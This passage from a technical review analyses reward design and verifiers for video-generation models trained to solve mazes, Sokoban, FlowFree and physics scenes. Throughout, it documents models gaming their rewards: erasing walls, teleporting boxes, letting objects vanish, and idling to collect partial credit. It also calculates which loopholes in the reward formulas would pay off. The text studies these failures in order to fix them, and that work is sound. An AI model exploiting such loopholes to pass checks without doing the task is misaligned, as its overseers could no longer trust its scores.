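Liu and colleagues conclude that a stronger penalty keeps the model close to its starting behaviour, which produces more efficient paths. The step deviations fit this explanation, but the exact-match scores support it only weakly. All the percentages are consistent with a test set of 72 mazes, which would mean exact matches on 45, 44 and 48 mazes in the three cases. Differences of one to four mazes could easily be due to chance.

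The model kept solving mazes without any penalty, probably because the reward depends on matching one stored path. Once a clip leaves that path, it can earn no more partial credit for later steps, so touring every corridor would score badly. The verifier also tracks a moving object, so it always receives a single walk. Colouring the corridors would not move the object, and it could lower the score for keeping the maze unchanged.

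This explanation is an inference, because the two projects differ in other ways. Liu and colleagues trained with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original network fixed. That may have limited how far their model could drift even without a penalty. They also used groups of 8 videos instead of 16, and a different set of mazes.

A direct test would keep Zhu and colleagues' model and mazes and vary only the KL penalty and a rule against branching. If the rule alone stopped the model from colouring every corridor, the missing rule would be the main cause. If the model without a penalty then found another way to satisfy the verifier without solving the maze, the rule would not fully replace the penalty. Zhu and colleagues varied only the penalty, using the original reward.

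## Changing the puzzle instead of solving it

A computer game stores the walls, targets and boxes and redraws them in every frame. A video model draws the whole scene itself, so it can erase a wall, move the target or remove a box that is in the way. A marker may then reach the goal without touching any wall visible at that moment, even though the model has not solved the puzzle shown in the first frame.

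Models change the puzzle in *VGI-Bench* even though its rules forbid it. In some clips, they reach a plausible final state by altering the target scene directly instead of carrying out the procedure. Objects also disappear, turn into something else or return to an earlier state, and in one maze a second car appears partway through the drive. The benchmark's human participants almost never broke these rules, but they had little opportunity to, because they marked their answers on the original picture or described them aloud.

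The benchmark deducts little for a single alteration to the puzzle. Each of the five maze rules earns 1/(x + 1), where x is the number of violations, and a wall that stays missing counts as one violation. If a wall vanishes and the judge finds no other fault, the clip scores (0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.9. A separate strict measure accepts only perfect clips. Seedance 2.0, the best model, averages 51.0 on the ordinary score but passes only 14.0 percent of the tasks on the strict one, though errors of every kind contribute to that gap.

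### How often models redraw the puzzle

*MMGR* (2025), a benchmark for image and video models, includes a measure of whether models alter the scene. In failed maze clips from Veo 3, wall segments disappear, new passages open and the target changes shape. To count such cases, a program finds the wall pixels in each frame and calculates their overlap with the original walls. The overlap is the area that both sets of walls cover, divided by the area that either covers. It must stay above 0.8 in every frame.

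Sora 2 failed this test on every maze, with an average overlap of 0.126. A manual review also found that its mazes bore little resemblance to the originals. Poor alignment could also lower the overlap, since thin walls stop matching if the picture shifts by a few pixels. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a VLM judge, detected a changed maze in only 45 to 67.5 percent of Sora 2's clips, depending on the maze type.

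Models also overwrite the given digits in Sudoku. Sora 2 and Wan 2.2 changed at least one of them in every clip, and Veo 3 did so in 80 to 91 percent of clips. Veo 3's 4×4 clips had altered digits in an average of 34.5 frames, so isolated misreadings cannot explain the result, although one misread frame would be enough to count as a change.

The maze figures for Veo 3 are harder to interpret. In 85 percent of its clips, the marker crossed a wall and the layout also failed the overlap test. *MMGR* treats the wall crossings as a cause of the layout failures. But each problem occurred in about 90 percent of the clips, so about 82 percent would show both even if the two were unrelated. The two are related, but their co-occurrence is little evidence of which came first. A marker that passes over a wall also hides some of its pixels, which slightly lowers the overlap even if the model hasn't changed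 the wall.

### Judging the path by the original maze

Altering a maze helps a model only if the checker judges the path by the altered picture. The image model GPT-4o-image redrew the maze in every picture. The VLM judge found a path from start to goal in 72.5 to 90 percent of these pictures, but the model's success rate was zero when the pixel program measured how much of the original maze's solution the path covered.

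The overlap test alone would miss a small change that opens a shortcut. A 5×5 maze with a single route between any two cells has 36 wall segments, including the outer boundary. A model could erase seven of them and still have an overlap of 29/36, or about 0.81. But to pass overall, a clip must also cover more than 95 percent of the original solution, and a shortcut through one of the gaps would not.

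A verifier that judges moves against a stored map can therefore ignore many changes to the scene. Photographs and ordinary videos are harder to judge because there may be no map. A verifier that rereads the walls from each frame also lacks this protection.

### The fidelity term in *Wan-R1*

Another approach is to give the model a reward for leaving the background alone. Wan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning via Video*, introduced a fidelity score for this purpose because a VLM's yes-or-no verdict on whether the maze had changed was too coarse. They used it to evaluate models. In *Wan-R1*, Liu and colleagues made it part of the training reward:

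fidelity = (1/M) · Σ (1 − C(m) / N(m))

The sum runs over M sampled frames. N(m) is the number of background pixels that the program can compare in frame m, and C(m) is the number that differ from the first frame by more than a fixed threshold. The score is thus the average share of the background that stays close to the first frame. The full reward is:

reward = 0.3 × exact match + 0.5 × precision + 0.2 × fidelity

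Exact match is an all-or-nothing comparison of the object's path with the stored shortest path. Precision is the share of the stored path that the object completes before its first wrong step.

The fidelity score measures how much of the picture changes, regardless of whether the change affects the puzzle. Suppose the model erases a wall that covers 1 percent of the background, and the wall is missing from half the sampled frames. Fidelity drops by 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, so the total reward drops by 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.001. A lighting change that pushes every background pixel past the threshold in every later frame would lower the reward by nearly 0.2, about 200 times as much, even though the puzzle stays the same.

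A penalty of 0.001 can still matter in GRPO. If all eight videos in a group follow the correct path and only one loses the wall, seven get a reward of 1 and the other gets 0.999. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation gives the video with the missing wall an advantage of about −2.65, which strongly discourages erasing the wall. But this requires the other seven videos to have identical fidelity scores. If harmless flicker makes those scores vary by two percentage points, the reward varies by 0.004, which obscures the 0.001 penalty for the missing wall.

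A model can also achieve high fidelity by redrawing the maze in the first frame of its clip and then keeping the new maze still, because later frames are compared with that first frame. This may partly explain why Sora 2 scored between 95.2 and 97.2 percent on the five puzzle types tested by Wan and colleagues but failed the overlap test on every maze in *MMGR*. The two benchmarks also use different mazes and measures, so the figures do not establish whether it does. Comparing each frame with the input image instead would detect the redrawn maze.

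### Does the term prevent wall removal?

Liu and colleagues write that the fidelity term stops the model from earning high path scores by changing the maze in later frames, for example by removing walls. But removing walls seems unlikely to earn high path scores even without that term, because the scores depend on a stored solution to the original maze.

Suppose the shortest path through a maze has 12 steps, and the model follows it for four steps, then erases a wall and takes a shortcut to the goal. Exact match is 0 and precision is 4/12. With a fidelity of 0.995, the total reward is about 0.37, compared with 1 for the correct path in an unchanged maze. Even without the fidelity term, the shortcut would score only 0.17, compared with 0.8 for the correct path.

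The path scores also do not test for walls. An object that takes a shortcut through a visible wall gets the same exact match and precision scores as one that takes the same path after the wall has been erased. Its fidelity score is slightly higher because the wall is still there. Erasing the wall could help indirectly, perhaps by making the object easier to draw or track, but the reward does not directly encourage it.

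The published experiments do not isolate the effect of the fidelity term, so they do not support the claim that it prevented wall removal. Liu and colleagues compare three rewards on regular mazes: a VLM judge, exact match alone, and exact match with precision. The run with exact match and precision has the same four results as their main model. If that run included the fidelity term, they report no otherwise identical run without it. If it did not, adding the term changed none of the four results.

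They do report how much of the background their models preserved. The table gives these fidelity scores in percent, with exact matches for comparison.

| Puzzle | Fidelity, original model | Fidelity after SFT | Fidelity after reinforcement learning | Exact match, SFT → reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular maze | 85.5 | 91.2 | 94.1 | 33.3 → 61.1 |
| Irregular maze | 97.4 | 98.1 | 98.1 | 56.9 → 47.9 |
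| Trapfield | 83.7 | 93.3 | 94.9 | 38.9 → 90.3 |
| 3D maze | 94.7 | 95.7 | 95.6 | 65.3 → 94.4 |
| Sokoban | 93.5 | 94.1 | 73.0 | 4.2 → 30.6 |

On the four puzzles without boxes, reinforcement learning left fidelity about the same or improved it. On Trapfield, where the object must avoid marked cells instead of walls, exact matches more than doubled and fidelity did not fall, so the model probably did not achieve that gain by altering much of the scene. It could still have made small changes, since a missing wall barely affects the fidelity score.

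Sokoban is the exception. Fidelity fell by 21.1 points while exact matches rose by 26.4 points, and the share of clips that reached the goal hardly changed (69.4 percent before and 68.1 percent after). Liu and colleagues say the drop "warrants further investigation" but don't explain it. They still conclude that their results come from better reasoning and not from visually deceptive clips, which is premature for Sokoban.

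The reward formula did little to discourage this outcome. Applied to the test averages, it gives the SFT model a reward of about 0.42 and the trained model about 0.47. The loss of fidelity lowers the reward by 0.042, but the gains in exact match and precision raise it by 0.092, so the total increases even if the model is damaging the scene.

Legal moves may account for part of the drop if the program counts boxes as background. But on a 5×5 board, moving one box changes at most two of the 25 cells, or 8 percent of the board. After training, an average of 27 percent of the background differed from the first frame. Other possible causes are vanishing boxes, redrawn floors and a general shift in colour, but the average does not show which of these occurred. The path scores would not detect a vanished box directly, because the tracker follows the agent. A program that replays every move could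 count vanished boxes.

A useful first step would be to report fidelity scores separately for the exact matches and the other clips. If the exact matches had kept their backgrounds, the damage would be in the failed clips and the gain would be more credible. The reward could also give extra weight to the pixels that define the puzzle, much as Zhu and colleagues give credit in FlowFree for keeping the coloured dots in place.

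### Vanishing objects in rewards based on physics

Rewards based on physical laws have a similar problem, because an object that disappears can no longer violate those laws. In *What about gravity in video generation?*, Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on five simple kinds of motion: free fall, horizontal and upward throws, and sliding down or up a ramp. After SFT on 50,000 simulated videos, they trained the model to minimise two penalties that a program calculates from the generated clips.

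The first penalty uses optical flow, an estimate of how far each part of the picture moves between two frames. If φ(t) is the flow at frame t, the penalty is:

motion penalty = ‖φ(t+1) − 2φ(t) + φ(t−1)‖²

This is zero when the acceleration is constant. For example, an object that moves 3, 5 and then 7 pixels gives 7 − 10 + 3 = 0. If it moves 3, 5 and then 9 pixels, the result is 2, and the penalty is 4. A motionless object or an empty scene also gives zero.

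The formula contains no value for gravity, so an object that hovers or accelerates steadily upwards satisfies it as well as one that falls. The formula can also penalise a correct clip. The simulated objects drop from at most 1.5 metres, so they land within about 0.55 seconds, but the clips last two seconds. If a clip shows the landing, the sudden stop breaks the constant acceleration and adds to the penalty. A model can avoid this added penalty by making the object fade away before it lands.

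The second penalty is supposed to block such solutions. Le and colleagues call it mass conservation, but it measures how much the generated clip differs from a simulated reference clip, rather than mass. The program passes both clips through V-JEPA 2, a model that turns video into numerical features, and calculates the distance between the two sets of features. A clip whose object has vanished should look different from the reference and receive a larger penalty. Mass would be of little use as a physical constraint here anyway, because it cancels out of the acceleration in all five kinds of motion.

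The group also trained the model with each of the two penalties alone to test them. The table compares the main runs. Residuals are the average departures from constant acceleration, multiplied by 1,000, and acceleration error is the difference from the simulated motion.

| Training | Average speed | Horizontal residual | Vertical residual | Acceleration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.102 | 0.51 | 1.14 | 3.32 |
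| Both penalties | 0.071 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 3.04 |
| Motion penalty only | 0.034 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 2.53 |

With the motion penalty alone, the average speed fell by two thirds, and the group shows clips in which objects vanish. They describe this as reward hacking. Adding the second penalty helped. The model with both penalties kept more than twice as much motion as the one with the motion penalty alone, and its error against the simulated positions was 12.4 percent below the SFT model's, compared with 3.9 percent for the motion penalty alone.

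The residuals, however, do not fit the simple explanation that the model perfected its reward by generating motionless objects. A model trained only on the motion penalty should have the lowest residuals. Its vertical residual is the lowest, but its horizontal residual is nearly twice that of the SFT model, and the sum of the two is almost double that of the model trained with both penalties. Le and colleagues say the model drives all velocities to zero, but a third of the average speed remained. They do not report how many objects vanished.

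The acceleration error can be misleading in evaluation as well as in training. It was lowest for the model that had lost most of its motion. One likely reason is that calculating acceleration magnifies small jitters between frames, so an object that barely moves can have a smaller error than one that falls correctly but shakes. Averaged over the group's five measures, the motion penalty alone improved on SFT by 8.10 percent and both penalties together by 9.75 percent. The two models look similar on these averages, although one had learned to make objects disappear.

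Even with both penalties, the average speed was 30 percent lower than after SFT. That could be a correction if the SFT model moved objects too fast, or a milder form of the same collapse. The average speed in the simulated clips would help distinguish the two, but the comparison doesn't include it. The resemblance penalty alone improved the five measures by only 0.25 percent on average, so its main effect is to restrain the motion penalty.

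A more direct restraint would be to require that the object stay visible and keep roughly the same size, which would not need a reference clip. The check could use SAM2, the segmentation program Le and colleagues already use to locate objects when they evaluate their clips. An object that never moves would still pass, so the reward would also need a rule about how far the object should travel.

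## Checking every step of the video

A clip has process validity if every change from frame to frame obeys the rules of the task. A program can test for this by reading the state of the puzzle in each frame, inferring which move would turn one state into the next, checking that move against the rules, and recording the first violation.

### How to judge a Sokoban move

In Sokoban, the state consists of the worker's cell and the set of cells that contain boxes. Zhu and colleagues use this representation in the solver that checks their levels, and a checker can apply the solver's rules to a generated clip. Only two changes to the state are legal. The worker can move one cell without pushing a box, or step into a box's cell and push the box onto the empty floor beyond it.

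Suppose the worker stands on cell 2 of a six-cell row, with a box on cell 3 and a target on cell 6. The table shows four possible next states.

| Next state | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Worker on 3, box on 4 | Push | Legal |
| Worker on 1, box on 2 | Pull | Illegal, because the worker stepped onto empty floor and the box should have stayed on 3 |
| Worker on 2, box on 6 | Teleport | Illegal, because the box moved without a push |
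| Workers on 1 and 2, box on 3 | Duplicated worker | Illegal, because the level has only one worker |

The verifier needs two frames to detect the pull or the teleport, because the board looks normal before and after. It can detect the extra worker in a single frame by counting workers, but this count has to be a separate step. A state reader that returns only the best match for a worker would report one position and miss the copy.

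Unlike in this table, a box in a real clip takes several frames to slide from one cell to the next. *ViDecide* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares only settled states, in which nothing is halfway between cells. Fast movement can also be ambiguous. If the worker goes from cell 2 to cell 4 while the box goes from 3 to 5, the clip may contain two legal pushes or one illegal jump. The verifier accepts the change only if some frame shows the state in between, with the worker on 3 and the box on 4.

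### Half the reward for the result, half for the moves

A verifier that has judged every move can use the verdicts in different ways. Zhu and colleagues turn them into partial credit:

Sokoban reward = 0.5 × final state + 0.5 × process

The final-state score measures whether the boxes are on their targets at the end. The process score is the fraction of valid transitions.

Suppose a level has one box, and a clip of it contains ten transitions. The first nine are legal, but in the tenth the box teleports onto the target. The reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 9/10 = 0.95. A clip with ten legal moves that leaves the box short of the target earns 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The teleport therefore loses 0.05 for the illegal move but adds 0.5 for getting the box onto the target.

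The penalty for one illegal move also shrinks as the clip gets longer. With 60 transitions, it is less than 0.01. Legal solutions are hardest to find in long levels, so the penalty is weakest where a shortcut would raise the model's reward most.

GRPO can cancel even the small penalty. Suppose a group of four clips contains the teleport, with a reward of 0.95, and three legal but unfinished attempts, with 0.5 each. The teleport's advantage is about +1.73. A perfect solution in its place would get the same advantage, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. If the group instead contains a perfect solution, the teleport and two unfinished attempts, the advantages are about +1.10, +0.89 and −1.00 for each unfinished attempt. Training then favours the legal solution slightly but still reinforces the teleport.

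One remedy would be to give the half point for the final state only when every transition is legal. The teleport clip would then earn 0.45, less than the legal but unfinished attempt. Multiplying the two scores, as the maze reward does, would not help, because the teleport clip would earn 0.9 and the unfinished attempt nothing.

The reward for a motionless video depends on how the program counts unchanged frames, which Zhu and colleagues do not specify. If two identical frames count as a valid transition, a motionless video gets a perfect process score and earns 0.5. This is the same reward as for a legal but unfinished attempt, and more than the 0.35 for an unfinished attempt with three illegal moves out of ten. The model could therefore earn more by generating a motionless video than by attempting the task and making mistakes. If the program counts only transitions in which something moves,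 a motionless video has none, and its process score is 0/0. The programmer then has to choose a value, and choosing 0 removes the reward for doing nothing.

Counting unchanged frames would also reduce the penalty for cheating. Zhu and colleagues' clips have 81 frames and so 80 transitions. A clip with one teleport and no other violation would score about 0.994, no matter how few moves it contained.

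The trained model did not learn to produce motionless clips. A motionless clip reproduces none of the reference solution's moves, while the share the model reproduced rose slightly during reinforcement learning, from 11.9 to 12.5 percent.

It is less clear whether the model learned illegal shortcuts, because accounts of the success test differ. Zhu and colleagues mention no tolerance for invalid moves, but Zhang and colleagues say the test accepts a Sokoban clip with up to half of its transitions invalid. If that is right, a clip with one pulled box could pass, and the rise in Sokoban success from 2.9 to 6.1 percent may include illegal solutions.

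### Strict success

Strict success requires the clip to reach the goal and every transition to be valid. The clip with the teleport, the unfinished attempt and the motionless video all fail this standard.

Zhang and colleagues used strict success to compare three ways of generating a solution. They fine-tuned the 5-billion-parameter Wan2.2 model on correct solutions and tested it on 1,000 Sokoban levels. The standard version generates all the frames of a clip together. The other two generate the clip in order, either 32 or 4 frames at a time, and base each group of frames on the earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues call the 4-frame version "frame-wise" because the model compresses four video frames into one internal frame. These two versions also control when the clip ends, and they signal the end by drawing a red border around the picture.

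The table gives the results in percent. Both scores in each row come from the same clips.

| How the model generates frames | Boxes on targets at the end | Strict success | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 98.2 | 50.8 | 47.4 |
| 32 at a time | 84.5 | 75.0 | 9.5 |
| 4 at a time | 83.5 | 83.0 | 0.5 |

Checking only the final frame would rank the standard model first by a wide margin, but the strict test ranks it last. Of its 982 clips that ended correctly, 474 broke a rule on the way. In these clips, boxes vanished or reappeared, the worker split in two, or objects teleported. The frame-wise model had only five such clips out of 835.

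This comparison is better controlled than VIPER's, in which a VLM judged very different models on a mixture of tasks. Here a fixed program scored versions of one model trained on the same puzzles. The standard model also received no reward for the final state that could have encouraged shortcuts. It was trained only on videos in which every move was legal, yet it still learned to reproduce the ending more reliably than the moves.

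The difference was larger on harder levels. With three boxes, the standard model had a strict success rate of 11.8 percent, compared with 54.4 percent for the frame-wise model.

These rates can be compared with each other but not with Zhu and colleagues' results, where the SFT model passed 2.9 percent of the Sokoban levels. Zhang and colleagues redrew the puzzles in a new style, trained a separate model for each game and concentrated training on the noisy early stage of generation, so their higher scores do not mean that their test was easier.

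### Testing commercial models on small samples

Zhang and colleagues also tested two commercial models, Seedance 2.5 and Veo 3.1, without training them on the puzzles. To limit costs, they used only 20 or 30 puzzles from each group. The planning tasks include sliding puzzles and routing a snake through a grid. The robot tasks involve moving blocks in a simulator.

| Test | Puzzles | Seedance 2.5 (%) | Veo 3.1 (%) |
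|---|---|---|---|
| FlowFree | 20 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Sokoban | 20 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Planning tasks | 30 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| Robot tasks | 30 | 6.7 | 0.0 |

The paper reports these as strict success rates, but the criterion was more relaxed. The group had built its verifiers for the look and pace of its own videos, so it also reviewed the commercial clips by hand. It accepted solutions that were longer than necessary and allowed minor errors.

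A score of 5 percent on Sokoban means one success in 20, so the true success rate could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 25 percent. That range is too wide to rank the two models on Sokoban, but both scored far below the fine-tuned frame-wise model. Veo 3.1 was also at a disadvantage because its clips last only eight seconds. At four moves a second, the rate in the group's own videos, a 51-move solution takes almost 13 seconds.

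### How good are the strict verifiers?

Zhang and colleagues had a coding agent write each verifier from a few general rules and revise it until it accepted every reference video. The finished verifiers for the games and planning tasks accept all of their reference videos, and the robot verifier accepted all 540 expert videos the group tested it on.

These checks show that the verifiers rarely reject a correct solution drawn in the expected style. They provide little evidence of how often the verifiers accept wrong solutions, because every reference video is correct and even a verifier that accepted everything would pass.

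Generated videos with human labels are a better test. The group reports that its full robot verifier agreed with people on over 95 percent of 140 generated videos. It describes a similar validation for the other verifiers but gives no agreement rate for Sokoban. The Sokoban verifier found violations in almost half of the standard model's clips, so it clearly catches many of them. But the frame-wise model's difference is only 0.5 points, so a few missed violations would change it noticeably.

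A checker's rules can also be stricter than the game's. In FlowFree, players may draw the colours in any order and start again if they make a mistake. Zhang and colleagues' verifier requires one continuous path over the board. Each new cell has to extend the current colour from its tip, and the next colour can start only when the current one is complete, at a dot beside the last painted cell. These rules match the training videos, but a clip that solved the puzzle in another order would fail. Low scores on this test therefore reflect failures to follow the drawing procedure as well as failures to solve the puzzle.

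Most prompts in the planning tasks ask for the shortest solution, so a legal solution with redundant moves also fails. Without this requirement, the frame-wise model would have scored 85.7 percent instead of 74.8.

In Maze, by contrast, the rules may be too loose. The drawn path must stay off the walls and remain connected to the start throughout, and by the end it must connect the start to the goal. These rules would reject a path that appeared in disconnected pieces. As the paper states them, they would not reject a video in which colour spread outwards from the start until it filled every corridor. Each step would follow the rules, and the final picture would be the coloured-in maze that received full marks from Zhu and colleagues' reward. Checking more frames would not catch this, because the stated rules do not forbid branching.

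### Checking a sample of frames

In VIPER, Li and colleagues give the VLM judge a set of frames, S, sampled at regular intervals. Their pass condition combines the outcome and process checks:

pass = some frame in S meets the goal (outcome) and every frame in S obeys the constraints (process)

The result depends heavily on how many frames the judge sees. The table shows the scores, in percent, at three sampling rates.

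| Frames per second | Veo 3.1, process | Veo 3.1, pass | Sora 2, process | Sora 2, pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33.7 | 28.2 | 35.4 | 28.0 |
| 1 | 21.8 | 20.3 | 31.0 | 23.3 |
| 2 | 16.5 | 15.4 | 32.0 | 21.9 |

Veo 3.1's pass rate fell by almost half, from 28.2 to 15.4 percent. Its outcome score fell only from 61.5 to 58.9 percent, so nearly all of the drop came from the process condition. At two frames per second, the judge still receives only 16 of the 192 frames in an eight-second clip. Since the pass rate was still falling at that sampling rate, the judge was probably missing more violations.

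However, some of the drop may come from false alarms. Suppose the judge wrongly objected to 2 percent of valid frames, independently of one another. It would then fail about 8 percent of valid clips when it saw 4 frames and about 28 percent when it saw 16. The judge also does not seem fully consistent. Sora 2's process score rose slightly when the sampling rate increased from one to two frames per second, but if the verdicts on the original frames had stayed the same, adding frames could only have lowered the score or left it unchanged.

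As written, the process condition can also miss illegal moves because it tests each frame separately. A Sokoban board looks legal before and after a teleport, although the move itself breaks the rules. The judge receives all the frames together and may detect the teleport, but the formula does not require it to compare neighbouring frames.

Sparse sampling also makes such a comparison harder. If a clip shows four moves a second and the judge samples one frame a second, it can check only whether some legal sequence of four moves connects one sampled board to the next. This check would not catch a box that teleports to a place it could have been pushed to in that time.

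The outcome condition has a different loophole, since it is met if the goal appears even once. A model could show one candidate answer after another, or move a marker to the goal and out again. The process condition would prevent this only if the rubric forbids changing an answer or leaving the goal. Zhang and colleagues' stopping signal, a red-bordered frame, handles the problem more neatly. The verifier ignores that frame and everything after it, so a model that stops in time cannot spoil its solution, and one that passes through the goal and continues gets no credit for reaching it.

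### Rewarding a plausible process in everyday scenes

Unlike Sokoban, everyday actions have no complete rulebook. *EgoForge* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to generate first-person videos of tasks such as pouring coffee. Its reward relies largely on VLM judges and has four parts, each worth up to two points, which cover the goal, the stability of the scene, the plausibility of the events and picture quality.

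The goal part gives up to one point for making the required changes and up to one point for a final frame that matches a target picture. A model could earn the second point without performing the task by showing the target picture in every frame.

Several other terms could lower the score of such a clip. It would earn little for carrying out the task, because nothing in it changes. The scene part compares the video with the starting picture and penalises background details that appear only in the target picture. This works best when the target picture comes from a different place, because if both pictures show the same kitchen, there may be few such details to penalise.

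The plausibility part may help less than intended. It gives up to one point for obeying physics and up to one for causal logic, which requires a visible cause before each effect, such as a hand grasping a cup before the cup moves. A video that repeats one still picture has no impossible motion and no effect without a cause. A judge that applied the criteria literally could give it full marks for plausibility, just as a Sokoban verifier might reward a worker who never moves.

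When Shen and colleagues trained the model without the plausibility term, the error in its motion, compared with real videos, rose from 2.83 to 3.70, a larger increase than when they removed any other part. This is good evidence that the term improves motion, but it does not show how well the term resists shortcuts, because the error is an average over ordinary test clips, few of which may contain a shortcut.

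### Continuing from the last valid frame

A step-by-step verifier can also report where a clip went wrong. Jun, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Backtracking Search for Test-time Generative Video Reasoning*, use that position to repair a clip without further training. They define the first failure frame as follows:

F = the smallest t for which frames 1 to t contain an invalid transition

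If the clip contains no invalid transition and reaches the goal, F is one more than the number of frames. Otherwise, the program keeps the frames before frame F and has the model generate a new continuation. The model compresses video in blocks of four frames, so the program rounds the number of frames it keeps down to a multiple of four. For example, if the first failure is in frame 38, it keeps the first 36 frames. The program stores the valid beginnings from several attempts, extends the most promising one and repeats the process until it finds a solution or uses up its budget.

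Jun and colleagues compared restarting from valid frames with generating clips from the start and picking out any that succeeded. Each method could generate up to 20 clips or continuations per puzzle. On hard mazes, restarting raised success from 60.0 to 81.0 percent. On mazes with keys and doors whose solutions were longer than any in training, it raised success from 0.7 to 22.7 percent, and every solution came from a restarted clip.

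The method works well on mazes partly because most mistakes come early. On the hard mazes, 72.7 percent of failed attempts went wrong in the first fifth of the route. Each restart from the beginning exposes the model to the same difficult stretch again.

When the model continues a video, it evidently depends on the motion in the earlier frames as well as on the last valid frame. Jun and colleagues took 40 mazes that the method had already repaired and gave the model only the last valid frame of each. It solved one. The selection exaggerates the contrast, because they used only mazes that the full method had solved. But the result is still surprising, since one frame of a maze contains everything a rule-based solver needs to continue.

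The same verifier guides the search and decides whether a clip counts as solved. With up to 20 attempts, the search has many chances to find a clip that the verifier wrongly accepts. Generating fresh clips instead benefits from the same errors, so the comparison between the two methods is reasonably fair, but both success rates could be too high.

Restarting helped much less in Sokoban, where the success rate was 82.7 percent, compared with 82.0 percent for fresh clips. A likely reason is that a legal move, such as pushing a box into the wrong corner, can make the puzzle unsolvable. A verifier that checks only for rule violations would keep a beginning that contains such a move, and the remaining attempts would then start from a position that can't be solved.

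Jun and colleagues therefore added a solver that calculates how many moves remain and whether the level is still solvable. The search then ranks a short beginning that can still succeed above a longer one that cannot. This raised Sokoban success by 4.2 to 10.2 points, depending on how the search divided its attempts between new clips and continuations. For sliding puzzles, they counted a legal move as a failure if undoing it was the only best next move, and the program restarted from the position before that move.

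## Partial credit and fine-grained scores

A yes-or-no reward is hard to game if its test is complete, because a clip scores zero unless it shows the whole puzzle solved. This also means that a model that rarely succeeds learns little from the reward. Partial credit lets the model learn from puzzles it cannot yet solve, but the model can earn some of that credit without getting closer to a solution.

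GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every clip gets the same reward. If a model solves a puzzle with probability p, the chance that a group of 16 clips contains both successes and failures is:

1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶

Average success rates suggest that 99.9 percent of groups on Maze and 32 percent on FlowFree would teach something to the SFT model that Zhu and colleagues started from. The FlowFree estimate is too high because it assumes that all boards are equally hard. If the model solved only the easiest tenth of the boards, and solved those 24 percent of the time, only about 10 percent of the groups would teach it anything.

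### Where a yes-or-no reward is enough

Zhu and colleagues tested this by training with a sparse reward based only on their success test. The table compares the resulting success rates, in percent, with those of their main run, which used dense rewards.

| Puzzle | After SFT | Sparse reward, 1,000 steps | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 66.1 | 72.9 | 72.2 |
| FlowFree | 2.4 | 2.5 | 7.9 |

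With the sparse reward, the Maze score rose at every checkpoint, while the FlowFree score stayed between 2.3 and 2.6 percent. The 0.7-point difference on Maze is seven puzzles out of 1,000, which could easily be chance. On FlowFree, the model solved 79 boards with the dense reward and 25 with the sparse reward, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The two runs may have differed in length, since the paper gives one in steps and the other as a single pass over the training data. The paper also says that the sparse reward gave little useful signal on Sokoban, but reports no Sokoban figures for that run.

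Language-model agents have the same problem. *T1* (2026) trains agents on long tasks in a computer terminal. A yes-or-no reward gave every failed attempt zero, even when the agent had met some of the requirements, so *T1* switched to a reward based on the number of checks passed.

### Credit for an untouched FlowFree board

The dense reward for FlowFree adds four scores:

FlowFree reward = 0.15 × validity + 0.35 × preservation + 0.30 × connectivity + 0.20 × filling

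Validity measures whether proper paths run from dot to dot, and preservation measures whether the original dots remain. Connectivity measures whether each colour's cells form a connected region, and filling is the share of the grid that the path colours cover.

A clip in which nothing happens keeps every dot, so it earns at least 0.35. This is the largest weight in the score, and it goes to the only requirement the model can meet by doing nothing. If the dots count as filled cells, the eight dots on a 5×5 board with four colours add another 0.20 × 8/25, or about 0.06.

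GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so partial credit that every clip in a group earns does not affect the advantages. For example, if every clip keeps the dots, each receives the same 0.35 for doing so. Rewards of 0.35, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.45 then produce the same advantages as 0, 0, 0 and 0.10.

The credit does matter when some clips damage the dots. Suppose three clips fill half the grid, paint over half the dots and join no colours. Each earns 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.275. A fourth clip leaves the board untouched and earns 0.35. Its advantage is about +1.73, so training pushes the model towards doing nothing.

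Zhu and colleagues' model did not learn to leave boards blank. That would have lowered the share of the reference solution it coloured correctly, which instead rose slightly during reinforcement learning, from 42.2 to 43.8 percent. SFT had probably helped by teaching the model to paint before reinforcement learning began.

A different loophole may have affected the FlowFree results. As the paper describes it, the success test does not forbid branching, so a colour could join its dots by a direct route and then spread sideways into the leftover cells. This avoids the hard part of the puzzle. The validity score may penalise it, but by at most 0.15. The stricter drawing rules of Zhang and colleagues rule it out.

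Nobody has reported how many of the 79 successful boards contain branches. The success rate more than tripled, while F1 against the reference solution rose only from 42.4 to 44.0. The model could have learned to finish boards it previously left almost complete, to find valid solutions other than the reference, or to fill gaps with branches.

### Adding scores and multiplying them

Multiplying the parts of a reward, as Zhu and colleagues do for Maze, prevents a high score on one part from making up for failure on another, but it also makes the whole reward zero if any part scores zero. This is fairly safe on Maze because most clips from the SFT model already connect the markers. On FlowFree, a product of all four scores would give zero to any board without a valid path, no matter how much of it was right, so the reward would be nearly as sparse as the yes-or-no test.

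Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VBVR-Pro*, a large collection of visual reasoning tasks with a scoring program for each test task, use both methods. Their programs add the scores for soft criteria and multiply where a task has hard constraints, such as staying out of the walls. The same idea could repair the FlowFree reward:

preservation × (0.15 × validity + 0.30 × connectivity + 0.20 × filling) / 0.65

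An untouched board would now earn roughly zero. The half-filled board with half its dots painted over would earn 0.5 × 0.10 / 0.65, or about 0.08, so a poor attempt would rank above no attempt. Zhu and colleagues did not test a version like this.

### Partial credit for following a stored path

For their mazes, Liu and colleagues give partial credit for the opening stretch of the correct route. Let m(j) be 1 if step j of the object's path equals step j of the stored shortest path, and 0 otherwise. For a stored path of n steps:

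exact match = m(1) × m(2) × … × m(n)

precision = [m(1) + m(1)m(2) + … + m(1)m(2)…m(n)] / n

Each term in the precision formula is a product, so one wrong step makes all later terms zero. The table shows the effect on a ten-step path. The last column is the full training reward, assuming perfect background fidelity. That reward weights exact match by 0.3, precision by 0.5 and background fidelity by 0.2.

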